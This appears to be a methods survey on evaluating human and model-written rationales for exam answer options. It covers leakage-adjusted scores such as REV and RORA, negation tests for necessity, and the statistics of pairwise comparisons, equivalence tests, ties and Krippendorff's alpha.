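After the edit, the first two rationales still fit only one option, so their specificity doesn't depend on repeating its wording. The third fails because its specificity came from that repetition. The last one also fails, even though it gives a sound reason for rejecting D. When an option is wrong because it is irrelevant, its topic may be the only thing that sets the rationale apart. Researchers should report pass rates before and after the edit, and read the rationales that fail only afterwards to see whether they contain a reason.

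A simpler control works for the long reasoning that newer models write before answering. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) ranked 12 models by how much their partial reasoning helped weaker models solve mathematics, science and law school admission questions. They then repeated the ranking using only the text before the correct answer first appeared. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.84, so leaked answers were not the main reason some models' reasoning helped more. This control is of little use for a one-sentence rationale, which may mention its option in the first few words.

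### REV: what a rationale adds to a restatement

*REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) measures how much information a rationale adds beyond a sentence that only restates the question and answer. For example, if the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is "refrigerator", the restatement is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator."

The researchers train two copies of T5 Large, a Google model from 2019, to predict the answer. One copy sees only the restatement, and the other also sees the rationale. The score is the difference between their predictions:

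REV = log P(answer, given restatement and rationale) − log P(answer, given restatement)

P is the probability the model assigns to the answer. If the rationale raises P from 50% to 80%, the score is log(0.8 ÷ 0.5), or 0.47 using natural logarithms. A score of zero means the rationale adds nothing to the restatement, and a negative score means the rationale makes the answer less likely.

To compare REV with human judgment, Chen and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate rationales for 230 ECQA questions. The rationales came from ECQA's human writers and from three versions of T5. REV ranked the four sources in the same order as the crowdworkers, while two older accuracy-based measures reversed two of them. In another test of 250 GPT-3 rationales, REV matched the crowdworkers' judgments of whether the rationale supported the answer 80% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing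 how many rationales the crowdworkers judged supportive. If they judged most of them supportive, a measure that rated every rationale as supportive would also match their judgments often.

REV also includes a small comparison of human and model rationales. On ECQA, the rationales T5 wrote when given the correct answer scored 0.78, about the same as the human ones (0.79). On the weaker CoS-E set, T5's rationales scored 0.41 and the human ones 0.24, so here too the result depends on which human rationales are used for comparison.

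### RORA: discounting the leaked answer

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, object that REV's restatement itself contains the answer. If a model can read the answer off the restatement, even an excellent rationale has nothing left to add. RORA uses the question alone as its baseline and tries to ignore any words in the rationale that give the answer away:

1. A very simple model learns to guess the answer from the rationale alone. It is too weak to follow the reasoning, so the words that most influence its guesses are probably leaks.
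2. A second model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer and leaves most of the rationale unchanged.
3. An evaluator learns to predict the correct answer from all the rewritten versions, with a penalty for relying on anything that helps in only some of them. The rewritten words now point to every answer, so the evaluator has to use the rest of the rationale.

The score compares this evaluator with one that sees no rationale:

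RORA = log P(answer, given question and rationale, with leaks discounted) − log P(answer, given question)

Jiang and colleagues rewrite the leaking words because simply masking them leaves clues. For example, the grammar around a gap can reveal that the missing word is "not", and models in their early trials exploited this.

Both measures were tested on ECQA's five-option questions and on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several facts. A good measure should score a human rationale about the same with or without "The answer is..." added to the end. It should also score both versions well above a restatement or the bare answer. The scales differ, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

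| Rationale | REV, yes-or-no | RORA, yes-or-no | REV, five options | RORA, five options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | −0.038 | 0.115 | 0.284 | 1.30 |
| Human, plus the answer | 0.145 | 0.119 | 0.271 | 1.33 |
| Question and answer restated | −0.005 | 0.043 | 0.013 | 0.325 |
| Answer only | 0.147 | 0.038 | −0.010 | 0.025 |

RORA passes on both kinds of question. REV works well on questions with five options but fails on the yes-or-no questions, where stating the answer scores higher than the human rationale. REV's evaluators are also given the restatement without the original question, so a rationale that only repeats the question can look informative. Jiang and colleagues gave REV such a rationale, which scored 0.436, higher than the human rationales in either column.

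RORA doesn't remove every advantage of restating the answer. On the five-option questions, the restatement scored 0.325, not far below the 0.398 for CoS-E's human rationales. The small gap may be due more to the quality of CoS-E's rationales than to a weakness in RORA, since some of them do little more than restate the answer.

Crowdworkers also rated rationales that four models wrote for 229 of the yes-or-no questions, judging whether each rationale supported the answer and how much information it added. RORA's average scores ranked the models in the same order as the crowdworkers did: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and Flan-T5. For individual rationales, RORA's scores had a correlation of 0.36 with the crowdworkers' ratings, compared with 0.05 for REV. The test used the kind of question on which REV does worst, so REV might do better on multiple-choice questions. With a correlation of 0.36,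 RORA is useful for comparing large batches of rationales but too unreliable for accepting or rejecting a single one.

GPT-4's rationales scored 0.283 on RORA, more than twice the score of the human-written ones. But the human-written rationales were only lists of relevant facts, without the reasoning that connected them. The comparison therefore shows the value of stating that reasoning more than it shows how well people explain answers.

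### Using these measures for exam rationales

REV and RORA measure support for an answer, not reasons for rejecting a particular option, so a good rationale against D might get a low score because it says little about why A is correct. Researchers could adapt RORA by training its evaluator to predict which option a rationale is about. This would be an automatic alignment test that adjusts for leakage, but training it would require thousands of rationales. REV's evaluators might also favour human rationales because they learn from human examples.

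Law school questions would also need a stronger evaluator than T5, but a strong evaluator may already know the answer. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, gave weaker models growing portions of a stronger model's reasoning and made them answer immediately. On competition mathematics, 94.5% of the weaker models' first correct answers came only once the text had stated the answer. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, 64.4% came before that point. The researchers attribute this partly to what the weaker models already knew. RORA subtracts what its evaluator can predict from the question alone, so if that prediction is nearly certain, even a good rationale will score close to zero.

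Neither measure checks facts. One generated rationale in Jiang and colleagues' examples gives the length of the Great Wall of China as 1,948 km and concludes that it could connect baseball teams in Los Angeles and Chicago, even though those cities are about 2,800 km apart. A rationale for a wrong answer can also score high on REV if it supports that answer with new information.

A rationale can also be true, specific and free of leakage but still irrelevant. "Fewer people drive when the schools are closed" could only be about A, so it would pass the alignment test, but the verdict on A doesn't depend on why people drove less. Kawabata and Sugawara used the test only for specificity, because they thought necessity might not be straightforward to assess.

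## How can necessity be tested directly?

Kawabata and Sugawara checked every rationale for specificity but relied on their instructions and entry test for necessity. Necessity is hard to test directly, partly because "necessary" has two meanings and most existing methods measure the one less relevant to exam rationales.

### Necessary to an argument or to a prediction

A rationale is necessary to an argument if denying it leaves the verdict unsupported, which is the sense used in Kawabata and Sugawara's instructions. It is necessary to a prediction if removing it changes what a reader or model answers. Someone who already knows that fewer cars mean fewer accidents will choose A in the speed-camera question even without a rationale stating this. The rationale is unnecessary to that person's answer, but the argument for A still depends on it.

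The second meaning has a simple formula:

necessity to a prediction = P(answer, with the rationale) − P(answer, without the rationale)

If a model gives answer A a probability of 0.9 with the rationale and 0.6 without it, the score is the difference, 0.3. REV and RORA make the same kind of comparison using logarithms.

In one experiment, Kawabata and Sugawara gave InstructGPT the main questions with and without the human rationales. The results show how far the two meanings can differ.

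| Rationales added to the question | InstructGPT's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.2% |
| For the correct option | 91.4% |
| For the incorrect options | 66.0% |
| For all options | 89.6% |

Removing the selective rationale lowers accuracy by 19 points, while removing the eliminative ones raises it by 6. By the formula, the human reasons for rejecting options would be harmful, although the workers wrote both kinds under the same rule. More likely, InstructGPT misinterpreted them. Workers could not call an option correct or incorrect, so the model may have treated a reason for rejecting an option as evidence for it.

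Making a rationale false can have a much larger effect than removing it. In *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, Zhang and Wu (2026) had a DeepSeek model answer questions from supplied documents and explain its answers, then check each answer in a separate step. Leaving out the rationale changed the final answer in 1% to 3% of cases, depending on the dataset, and changed the judgment of whether the documents supported the answer in 3% to 14%. Replacing a key name, date or place in the rationale with a wrong one changed that judgment in 34% to 55% of cases.

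This doesn't mean that the answers depended on the rationales. On one dataset, Zhang and Wu asked separately about the answer and the rationale. After a swap, the model still rated 90% of the answers as supported, but only 12% of the rationales as faithful to the documents, so its denials had mostly been responses to the false rationale. A test that uses denial therefore needs a question about the answer alone.

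### Removing the words that people highlight

Most research on removing rationales uses highlights, words that annotators mark in a text as evidence for a label. Researchers call these rationales too, although the annotators write nothing. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, scored human highlights from six datasets, including film reviews, fact-checked claims and Wikipedia comments that may contain personal attacks. They deleted the highlighted words and measured how much the probability of the model's original prediction fell. They counted any rise as zero, so the scores run from 0 to 1.

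Average scores ranged from 0.3 to 0.5 with RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 and the most accurate of the four tested. They were far lower with simpler models such as logistic regression, so the same highlights can appear necessary with one model and unnecessary with another. The scores also don't reflect how thorough the annotators were supposed to be. Those who marked the film reviews weren't told to find all the evidence, yet their highlights had the second-highest average with RoBERTa.

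Some low scores come from redundancy. One abusive comment contained two insults, and the annotators highlighted only one. Deleting the highlighted insult lowered the model's confidence that the comment was an attack by just 0.001, because the other insult was still there.

Some verdicts rest on the absence of something in the text. When a comment contained no attack, the annotators had nothing to highlight, so there was nothing to delete. Many reasons for rejecting an option also rest on an absence. One RULE worker rejected the option that two speakers disagree about whether most people value the family, because "The argument does not mention value to the people." No words in the passage correspond to that reason, so a deletion test can't measure it.

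A model may also favour one label regardless of the text. Carton and colleagues correct for this by dividing the score by the fall in probability when they delete the whole text:

normalised score = fall without the highlight ÷ fall without any text

If the probability falls from 90% to 70% without the highlight and to 50% without any text, the normalised score is 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or 0.5. In the fact-checking data, highlights for refuted claims scored higher than those for supported claims before this correction, which evened out the scores. Multiple-choice tests need a similar correction because models can often guess the answer from the options. InstructGPT answered 41% of RULE's main questions correctly without the passage, compared with 25% expected from random guessing.

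Even a corrected score would be a poor measure for free-text rationales. Deleting a written rationale, unlike deleting a highlight, leaves the evidence in the passage, so a strong model can still work out the missing step. A good rationale will therefore seem less necessary when the test uses a better model.

*PALRACE* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used human readers to test whether highlighted words are sufficient to support an answer, not whether they are necessary. Participants marked up to five important words in a passage. At least a week later, they answered a four-option question with only the marked words visible. They did about as well as people who read the whole passage on questions about facts (79.0% against 78.7%), but worse on questions about the passage's purpose (65.0% against 78.8%). A necessity test would hide the marked words and show the rest.

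Sufficiency scores from models are harder to interpret. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) concludes that these scores reflect how the words outside the highlight affect the prediction.

### A negation test for raters

To test whether an argument needs a rationale, researchers can ask people to suppose that it is false:

1. An editor who doesn't know who wrote the rationale writes its denial.
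2. A rater sees the passage, the question and all the options, with the correct one marked.
3. The rater reads the denial and supposes that it is true.
4. The rater says whether there is still a good reason for the verdict on the option and, if so, writes that reason down.

The rationale passes if no good reason remains. Raters here all consider the same denial, instead of each imagining their own as they do with the rating form for pairs. They also don't need to see the original rationale, which makes a model's style harder to recognise.

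Here is the test on two rationales for choosing A, the fall in traffic:

| Rationale | Denial | Does a good reason for A remain? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a third fewer cars on the road, accidents would have fallen even without the cameras. | With a third fewer cars on the road, accidents would not have fallen without the cameras. | No. The fall in traffic no longer offers another explanation. | Pass |
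| Fewer people drive when the schools are closed. | Just as many people drive when the schools are closed. | Yes. Traffic still fell by a third, whatever the cause. | Fail |

The sentence about schools, which would pass the alignment test, fails this one.

The denial should state only that the rationale is false. For example, "fewer cars mean fewer accidents" becomes "fewer cars do not mean fewer accidents." The stronger claim that fewer cars mean more accidents would turn A into evidence for the mayor, and exaggerated opposites like this could make many unnecessary rationales look necessary.

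Accurately denying a rationale also shows whether it claims too much. Suppose a rationale says that a third fewer cars would have cut accidents by exactly a third. If the true figure were a quarter, the rationale would be false, but A would still weaken the mayor's claim. The rationale fails the necessity test because the verdict requires only that accidents would have fallen.

Some rationales combine a fact from the option with a reason, as in "Traffic fell by a third, and fewer cars mean fewer accidents." The question tells readers to accept the option as true, so the editor should deny only the reason.

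Circular rationales are a bigger problem. The denial of "That the cameras cost more than planned does not weaken the mayor's claim" directly contradicts the verdict on D, so the rationale would pass without giving any reason. The editor should therefore remove any restatement of the verdict before denying the rationale, and fail the rationale if nothing is left.

To test a rationale that reports what the passage says, the rater has to imagine a different passage. In the RULE question about the family, the rationale for rejecting "no longer traditional" is that both speakers agree on this point. If one of them had said the opposite, the option would be a good answer, so the rationale meets even the strong version of the test in the workers' instructions.

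Some ReClor questions could help to select raters because they require the same skill. *MetaLogic* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reproduces one about a study in which people who dealt with problems directly had less gum disease than people who refused to think about them. A further premise is that stress can harm the immune system, and the conclusion is that a weakened immune system causes or aggravates some gum disease. Test-takers must identify an assumption that the argument requires.

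The correct option is that refusing to think about something troubling adds to stress. If that is false, nothing connects the study to the immune system. One incorrect option is that people who deal with problems directly always see a dentist at the first sign of trouble. Denying that helps the argument by removing a rival explanation for their healthier gums.

A separate group of raters should judge the verdicts without any denial, since raters who doubt the gold answer may say no good reason remains, regardless of what is denied. If 90% of raters find a good reason for choosing A without the denial and 20% do with it, the denial lowers the share by 70 percentage points.

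### When an option is wrong for two reasons

When an option is wrong for two independent reasons, as in the staff-party question, both reasons fail a strict negation test because the option is still wrong when only one is negated. Redundant highlights have the same problem. Deleting one insult didn't stop the comment from being an attack, because the other insult remained.

Strict scores are hard to compare across options because the more obviously wrong an option is, the more reasons there are to reject it and the fewer of them are strictly necessary. Eliminative rationales could therefore score lower than selective ones even if their writers did equally good work.

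The usual repair is to judge necessity within one line of argument. The rater then asks whether this particular argument survives the denial and ignores other arguments for the same verdict. The negation test already collects the information for this, because raters write down any reason that remains:

| What remains after the denial | Strict test | Within one line of argument |
|---|---|---|
| No good reason | Necessary | Necessary |
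| The same argument, still intact | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
| A different argument for the same verdict | Unnecessary | Necessary |

Researchers can report both results, and the difference between them shows how often a second reason made a rationale dispensable.

One drawback is that someone has to decide where one argument ends and another begins. Annotators already disagree about which premises an argument leaves unstated, so they will probably disagree about this too.

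The repair also makes the test easier to pass. One rationale in the rating form rejects B, the cameras in the next town, because the mayor's claim concerns only this town. It fails the strict test but passes when the test is limited to its own line of argument, because that argument no longer works if the claim also covers other towns. The argument is still weak, since the effect of cameras in one town can be evidence of their effect in another.

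Raters therefore also need to judge whether the rationale, if true, is enough on its own to justify the verdict. This second judgment is about sufficiency, so the revised test no longer measures necessity alone.

### Removing one step at a time

Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, applied the removal test to long rationales that models wrote when judging whether claims on social media were real or fake. These rationales typically contain more than ten steps, such as checking the source or the scientific evidence. The researchers scored each step by removing it:

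contribution = log P(verdict, given all steps) − log P(verdict, given all steps except this one)

A positive score means the step made the model more confident in its verdict. In rationales that led to correct verdicts, about 43% of the steps scored below zero, and the researchers call these steps unnecessary. This figure is weaker evidence against the rationales than it seems, because most scores were close to zero, and steps with no real effect would score below zero about half the time by chance. Rationales for wrong verdicts had nearly the same share of negative steps, about 42%.

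Removing single steps can also understate necessity when a rationale gives several independent reasons. If five steps each give a good reason to think a claim is fake, the model can stay confident after any one of them is removed. In nearly half of the rationales by gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, almost every step scored below zero. Those steps were dispensable individually, but they may still have been necessary together.

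The researchers tested sufficiency by keeping only the highest-scoring steps. Two steps were enough in about 2.8% of the correct rationales, and four or fewer in 12.9%. These low figures may largely reflect a strict threshold. As printed, the formula requires the log probability with the selected steps to be at least 99% of the log probability with all of them. Because log probabilities are negative, 99% of one is a slightly higher number, so the model must be more confident with a few steps than with the full rationale.

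The scores were still useful for choosing training data. Wang and colleagues combined them with a second measure, which favours useful checks that recur in different models' rationales for the same claim. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the 200,000 rationales they selected. Its accuracy averaged 83% over four test sets, compared with 76% after training on all 598,000 rationales with correct verdicts. Similar-sized sets from single Qwen models, filtered only for correct verdicts, gave 76% to 79%, so the smaller quantity of data doesn't explain the gain. But these comparisons don't separate the effect of necessity from the effects of the other scores.

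Testing necessity by removing steps suits the longer reasoning that models write before answering, but not a one-sentence exam rationale, which has no separate steps. The method works only if no step states the answer, because otherwise the model can read it there and all the other steps will look unnecessary.

### Checking whether the conclusion follows

*Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (Feng and Hunter, 2026) uses formal logic to check whether adding a premise makes a conclusion follow. It draws short arguments from Habernal and colleagues' dataset and pairs of story events from another dataset. In one story, Jane teaches piano but spends the morning drinking coffee and reading. The dataset's connecting premise is that none of her students had a lesson that day.

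DeepSeek v3.2 also wrote connecting premises, in chains of one to three steps. As in the researchers' work on pairs of statements, a program then translated the sentences into logic, treating similar expressions as equivalent. The table shows how often the conclusion followed in 250 cases from each dataset.

| Premise added | Stories | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 27.6% |
| The dataset's own | 52.0% | 29.2% |
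| DeepSeek, one step | 62.4% | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek, two steps | 66.0% | 49.6% |
| DeepSeek, three steps | 71.6% | 56.0% |

DeepSeek's premises seem much better than those in the datasets, but the method may favour DeepSeek. The formulas use "and" and "not" but have no direct way to express "if … then", so a conclusion follows mainly when the premises already contain something similar. The prompt told DeepSeek not to repeat the conclusion but also to write steps that finish with it, so the later steps were likely to resemble the conclusion.

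The check is also too lenient on the stories. Even with no connecting premise, it classified the second event as following from the first in half of the cases. In a separate test, half of the premises were helpful and half were not. The program's best F1 score for recognising that a conclusion followed was 0.67 on the stories and 0.58 on the arguments. Always answering "it follows" would score 0.67.

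Even a perfect version of this check would test sufficiency more than necessity. It would determine whether the premise and the stated facts are together enough for the conclusion, and a premise can be enough without being needed. For example, "Accidents always fall in proportion to traffic" would be enough to show that A weakens the mayor's claim. But if that premise is false, accidents may still tend to fall when traffic does, and A would remain the best answer.

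Researchers could test necessity more directly by running the program with the premise, without it and with its denial. If the premise is necessary, the conclusion should follow only in the first case. Feng and Hunter's comparison covers the first two cases but not the third. The program also uses only the premises it is given, so human raters would still have to look for other reasons that support the same verdict.

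## How many comparisons are needed, and how should they be analysed?

Kawabata and Sugawara judged the human rationale better in 35 of 50 pairs. That is probably enough to rule out chance, but the size of the human advantage remains very uncertain. Fifty pairs would also have been far too few to show that the two sources were equally good.

### What 35 wins out of 50 show

If the two sources were equally good, the human rationale would win each pair with a probability of 50%, like a coin toss. The binomial test gives the probability of a result at least this lopsided:

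P(35 or more wins) = [C(50, 35) + C(50, 36) + … + C(50, 50)] ÷ 2⁵⁰ = 0.0033

Here C(50, 35) is the number of ways to choose which 35 of the 50 pairs the human wins. An equally large win for the model would have been just as surprising, so the two-sided test doubles the figure to 0.0066, or about 1 in 150. Researchers usually call a result significant if this probability, called the p-value, is below 0.05.

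To estimate the size of the lead, researchers need a confidence interval, which is a range of true win rates that fit the data. The Wilson interval works well for small samples:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With a win rate p of 0.70, n = 50 pairs and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval runs from 56.2% to 80.9%.

There is some reason to favour the lower part of that range. In a study of 50 pairs, one side needs at least 33 wins (66%) for a significant result. If the true win rate were 60%, the study would reach significance only about 24% of the time, and when it did, it would overstate the lead.

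### When comparisons are not independent

The calculation so far treats every pair as a separate piece of evidence. But a writer who understands a passage well may write good rationales for all four of its options, and a writer who misreads it may spoil all four. The design effect measures how much information this costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

In this formula, m is the number of options from each question and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With four options per question and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1.6. Fifty comparisons then carry as much information as about 31 independent ones (50 ÷ 1.6). The interval widens to between 52.5% and 83.1%, and the p-value rises to about 0.025.

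Kawabata and Sugawara don't say how many questions their 50 options came from. The correction would matter if they took every option from a dozen questions. It would hardly matter if they drew the options at random from all 943 questions, because only about one pair of options would then share a question.

The correlation of 0.2 is a reasonable assumption. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how much such clustering matters when language models take tests. Correcting for it made the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a score) 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, a reading test with three or four questions per passage, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in ten languages. By the formula above, these ratios correspond to correlations of roughly 0.1 and 0.3. They are only a rough guide, because they concern right and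 wrong answers rather than preferences between rationales.

Researchers don't have to guess the correlation once they have their results. Miller's clustered standard error takes it from the data:

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Each s is the outcome of one comparison (1 for a human win, 0 for a model win), and s̄ is the average outcome. The sum covers all pairs of separate comparisons from the same question, counting each pair twice. If outcomes from the same question tend to agree, the sum is positive and the standard error grows.

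Comparing one model rationale with several human ones causes the same problem. *Guideline-augmented prompting improves comparative preference and response consistency* (Széll, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared models with three anaesthetists on 34 clinical questions, using a language model as judge. GPT-3.5-turbo won 69 of its 102 comparisons (67.6%). Treating all 102 as independent would give an interval of 58% to 76%. But each model answer appeared in three comparisons, so the researchers counted only the 34 questions as independent. Against one anaesthetist, GPT-3.5-turbo also won 67.6% of the time, with an interval of 51% to 81%.

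Extra ratings of the same material therefore add less information than new questions do. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, repeated each of 36 tasks 13 times. The design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, so 13 runs gave only as much information as between one and about five independent runs.

Votes from the same rater are also correlated, because that person's taste affects all of them. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a formula for judgments that all have correlation ρ with each other. It implies that they can never provide more information than 1/ρ independent judgments. Even if ρ is 0.01, thousands of votes from one rater provide no more information than 100 independent votes.

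The simplest precaution is to use one option per question and several raters. When questions or raters must repeat, researchers can fit a mixed-effects model, which estimates a separate adjustment for each question and each rater. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) recommends checking this model against Miller's method, because the model assumes the correlation is equally strong in every cluster.

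### Why no difference is not a match

Suppose the human rationales had won 27 of the 50 pairs and the model's 23. The p-value would be 0.67, far from significant, but the 95% interval for the human win rate would run from 40% to 67%. The result would be consistent with the model winning three pairs in five, or with the human writer winning two in three.

To show a match, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose a margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore, such as 10 percentage points either side of 50%. They then test whether they can reject the assumption that the true difference is at least that large, usually with two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin. At the 5% level, they can claim equivalence if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

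A result can fail both a significance test and an equivalence test. *Quality Perceptions and Intended Engagement in Response to AI-Generated and AI-Assisted News* (2024) compared readers' reactions to AI-generated and human-written news on five-point scales, with an equivalence margin of 0.20. For perceived quality, the difference was 0.04 and passed the equivalence test. For willingness to read such news in future, the difference was 0.16, which was not significant, but the estimate was too imprecise to show equivalence.

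The choice of margin can decide whether two systems count as equivalent, so researchers who choose it after seeing the interval for the difference can get the answer they want. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), two systems for adjusting sound counted as equivalent with a margin of 0.25 on a five-point scale. The 90% interval for the difference was 0.002 to 0.229, so they would have failed with a margin of 0.2.

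*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), a study of data labelling, bases the margin on how much human annotators normally differ. For rationales, researchers could have two qualified people write about the same options and measure how often raters prefer the better writer. If that writer wins 58% of the pairs, a model whose win rate stays within 8 points of 50% differs from people no more than they differ from each other. A 10-point margin is rather generous, since it would allow one side to win almost 60% of the pairs.

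### Sample sizes

A study's power is its probability of finding what it is looking for, if it is there. Most researchers plan for 80%. To detect a true win rate of 60%, they need this many comparisons:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ 0.1]² ≈ 194

The 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% significance level, the 0.84 from the 80% power and the 0.1 from the distance between 60% and 50%. To show that a true rate of 50% lies within 10 points of 50%, the calculation is:

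n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 214

Both results assume independent comparisons without ties and approximate the binomial distribution by a normal curve. An exact binomial test needs about 199 comparisons instead of 194.

| Distance from 50% | Comparisons to detect a true win rate this far from 50% | Comparisons to show that a true 50% rate is within this margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 783 | 856 |
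| 10 points | 194 | 214 |
| 15 points | 85 | 95 |
| 20 points | 47 | 54 |

Halving the distance roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed. With four options per question and a correlation of 0.2, the figures for 10 points rise to about 310 and 343.

The equivalence figures are optimistic because they assume a true win rate of exactly 50%. If it were 55%, which is within a 10-point margin, a study with 214 comparisons would show equivalence less than half the time.

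Lee suggests running a pilot of 30 to 100 comparisons and using its win rate to plan the main study. In Lee's example, a model wins 56% of 50 pilot comparisons, so the main study would need 731 comparisons for 90% power. But the 95% interval for that win rate is 42% to 69%, so the number actually needed could be far smaller or larger. Planning for the smallest difference that would matter is safer. A pilot is still useful for estimating how many ties to expect.

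### How ties change the calculation

The binomial test leaves out ties because they favour neither side, so the sample sizes for detecting a difference count only pairs with a winner. If 30% of pairs are ties, researchers need about 277 pairs to get 194 with a winner (194 ÷ 0.7). Ties are also more common when the models are closely matched. Lee examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous chatbots, and found a median tie rate of 11% for all frequently compared models and 21% for pairs in which each model's win rate was between 40% and 60%.

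For an equivalence test, ties are evidence. If raters often see no difference, that supports a match, and leaving those pairs out would discard the support. One way to include them is the formula in *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model, which counts each tie as half a win for both sides:

win rate = (wins + 0.5 × ties) ÷ (wins + ties + losses)

The medical comparison by Yang and colleagues shows that the two approaches can lead to different conclusions. On the 95 questions GPT-4V answered correctly, raters preferred the expert 19 times and GPT-4V 15 times, with 61 ties.

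| Treatment of ties | Expert win rate | 90% interval | Within 10 points of 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 55.9% | 42% to 70% | No |
| Half a win each | 52.1% | 47% to 57% | Yes |

The second row supports the view that GPT-4V was about as good as the experts on these questions, although nobody had set the margin beforehand. Counting each tie as half a win also makes the same margin more lenient. If 30% of pairs are ties, an overall win rate of 60% means that one side won 64% of the pairs with a winner. Researchers should therefore decide how to treat ties when they set the margin.

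A tie means different things depending on why the rater chose it. *TextSeal* (2026) used the same kind of equivalence test to check whether a hidden watermark affects the quality of AI-written answers. Its annotators could choose "both good" or "both bad". For the 2,000 English questions, the majority chose "both good" 1,482 times and "both bad" 92 times. For the 1,000 Arabic questions, the majority chose "both good" 168 times and "both bad" 287 times. In a study of necessity, two sources could pass an equivalence test because neither gives a necessary reason, so passing would not show that either source is good.

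### Which results to report separately

Necessity and specificity need separate results because a model can match people on one but not the other. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) compared model-written exam questions with questions from the SAT, a US college admission test. The two kinds were equivalent on many criteria, but on six others the result depended on the judge or the method of analysis, which a single overall score would have hidden.

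Researchers should also report results separately for selective and eliminative rationales. Suppose 12 of the 50 options had been correct, and human rationales had won six of those pairs and 29 of the 38 pairs about incorrect options. The total would still be 35 to 15, but the human lead would come entirely from eliminative rationales. With only 12 selective pairs, the gap between 50% and 76% could still be due to chance. Researchers should test that gap directly, because a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other don't establish that the groups differ.

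The third split is by whether the model can answer the question. If the model is given the gold answer before it writes the rationale, researchers can first ask it the question without the answer. Strong models make few errors, so this split needs many questions. A model that is right 90% of the time would have to answer about 1,940 questions to produce 194 errors, and that is roughly twice as many questions as RULE contains.

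Two criteria, two kinds of rationale and two answer outcomes (right or wrong) give eight results. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 0.05 level would be 34%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes Holm's correction for multiple tests. The correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 8, the next with 0.05 ÷ 7 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. If the 35-to-15 result had the smallest p-value of the eight, its p-value of 0.0066 would narrowly miss the first threshold of 0.00625.

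A claim that a model matches people on both criteria needs no correction for multiple testing, because the model has to pass both equivalence tests. But the study needs more comparisons, because with 80% power for each criterion, the chance of passing both is only 64% if the two tests are independent.

### How to calculate Krippendorff's alpha

Raters who agree on 60% of rationales may be doing little better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

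alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) has a worked example in which two observers, Meg and Owen, classify ten items as 0 or 1. Suppose the items are rationales and 1 means "necessary". The table shows how many rationales received each combination of ratings.

| | Owen chose 1 (necessary) | Owen chose 0 (not necessary) |
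|---|---|---|
| Meg chose 1 (necessary) | 1 | 1 |
| Meg chose 0 (not necessary) | 3 | 5 |

Meg and Owen disagree on four (3 + 1) of the ten rationales, so the observed disagreement is 4 ÷ 10, or 0.40. Their 20 ratings contain 14 zeros and six ones. Two ratings drawn at random from these would differ with a probability of (2 × 14 × 6) ÷ (20 × 19), or 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40 ÷ 0.442, or 0.095.

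Content analysts commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.8. By that standard, Meg and Owen's ratings are too unreliable for judging individual rationales.

Alpha can also be low when raters agree almost all the time. Suppose Meg calls all ten rationales necessary and Owen calls nine of them necessary. They disagree on only one rationale, or 10%, but because 19 of their 20 ratings are "necessary", the disagreement expected by chance is also 10%, so alpha is 0. These ratings vary too little to show whether the raters can tell good rationales from bad ones. Testing that requires a sample with both good and bad rationales.

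For comparisons between two rationales, alpha depends on how researchers code the votes. If all raters prefer the model's rationale two times out of three, alpha is near 0 when the codes are "human" and "model", but about 0.11 when the codes are "left" and "right" and the model's rationale appears equally often on each side. Papers should state which coding they used.

### What low agreement means

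Low agreement can come from vague instructions, real differences in taste or rationales of equal quality. To help tell these causes apart, researchers can show each rater some pairs twice, a few days apart and with the sides swapped, and include pairs in which one rationale has a known fault, such as a blanket dismissal that fits three options.

| Cause of low agreement | Planted bad rationales | Same rater, same pair again |
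|---|---|---|
| Vague instructions | Raters often miss the fault | Answers may or may not change |
| Differences of taste | Raters notice the fault | Answers mostly stay the same |
| Equal quality | Raters notice the fault | Answers often change, or the rater declares a tie both times |

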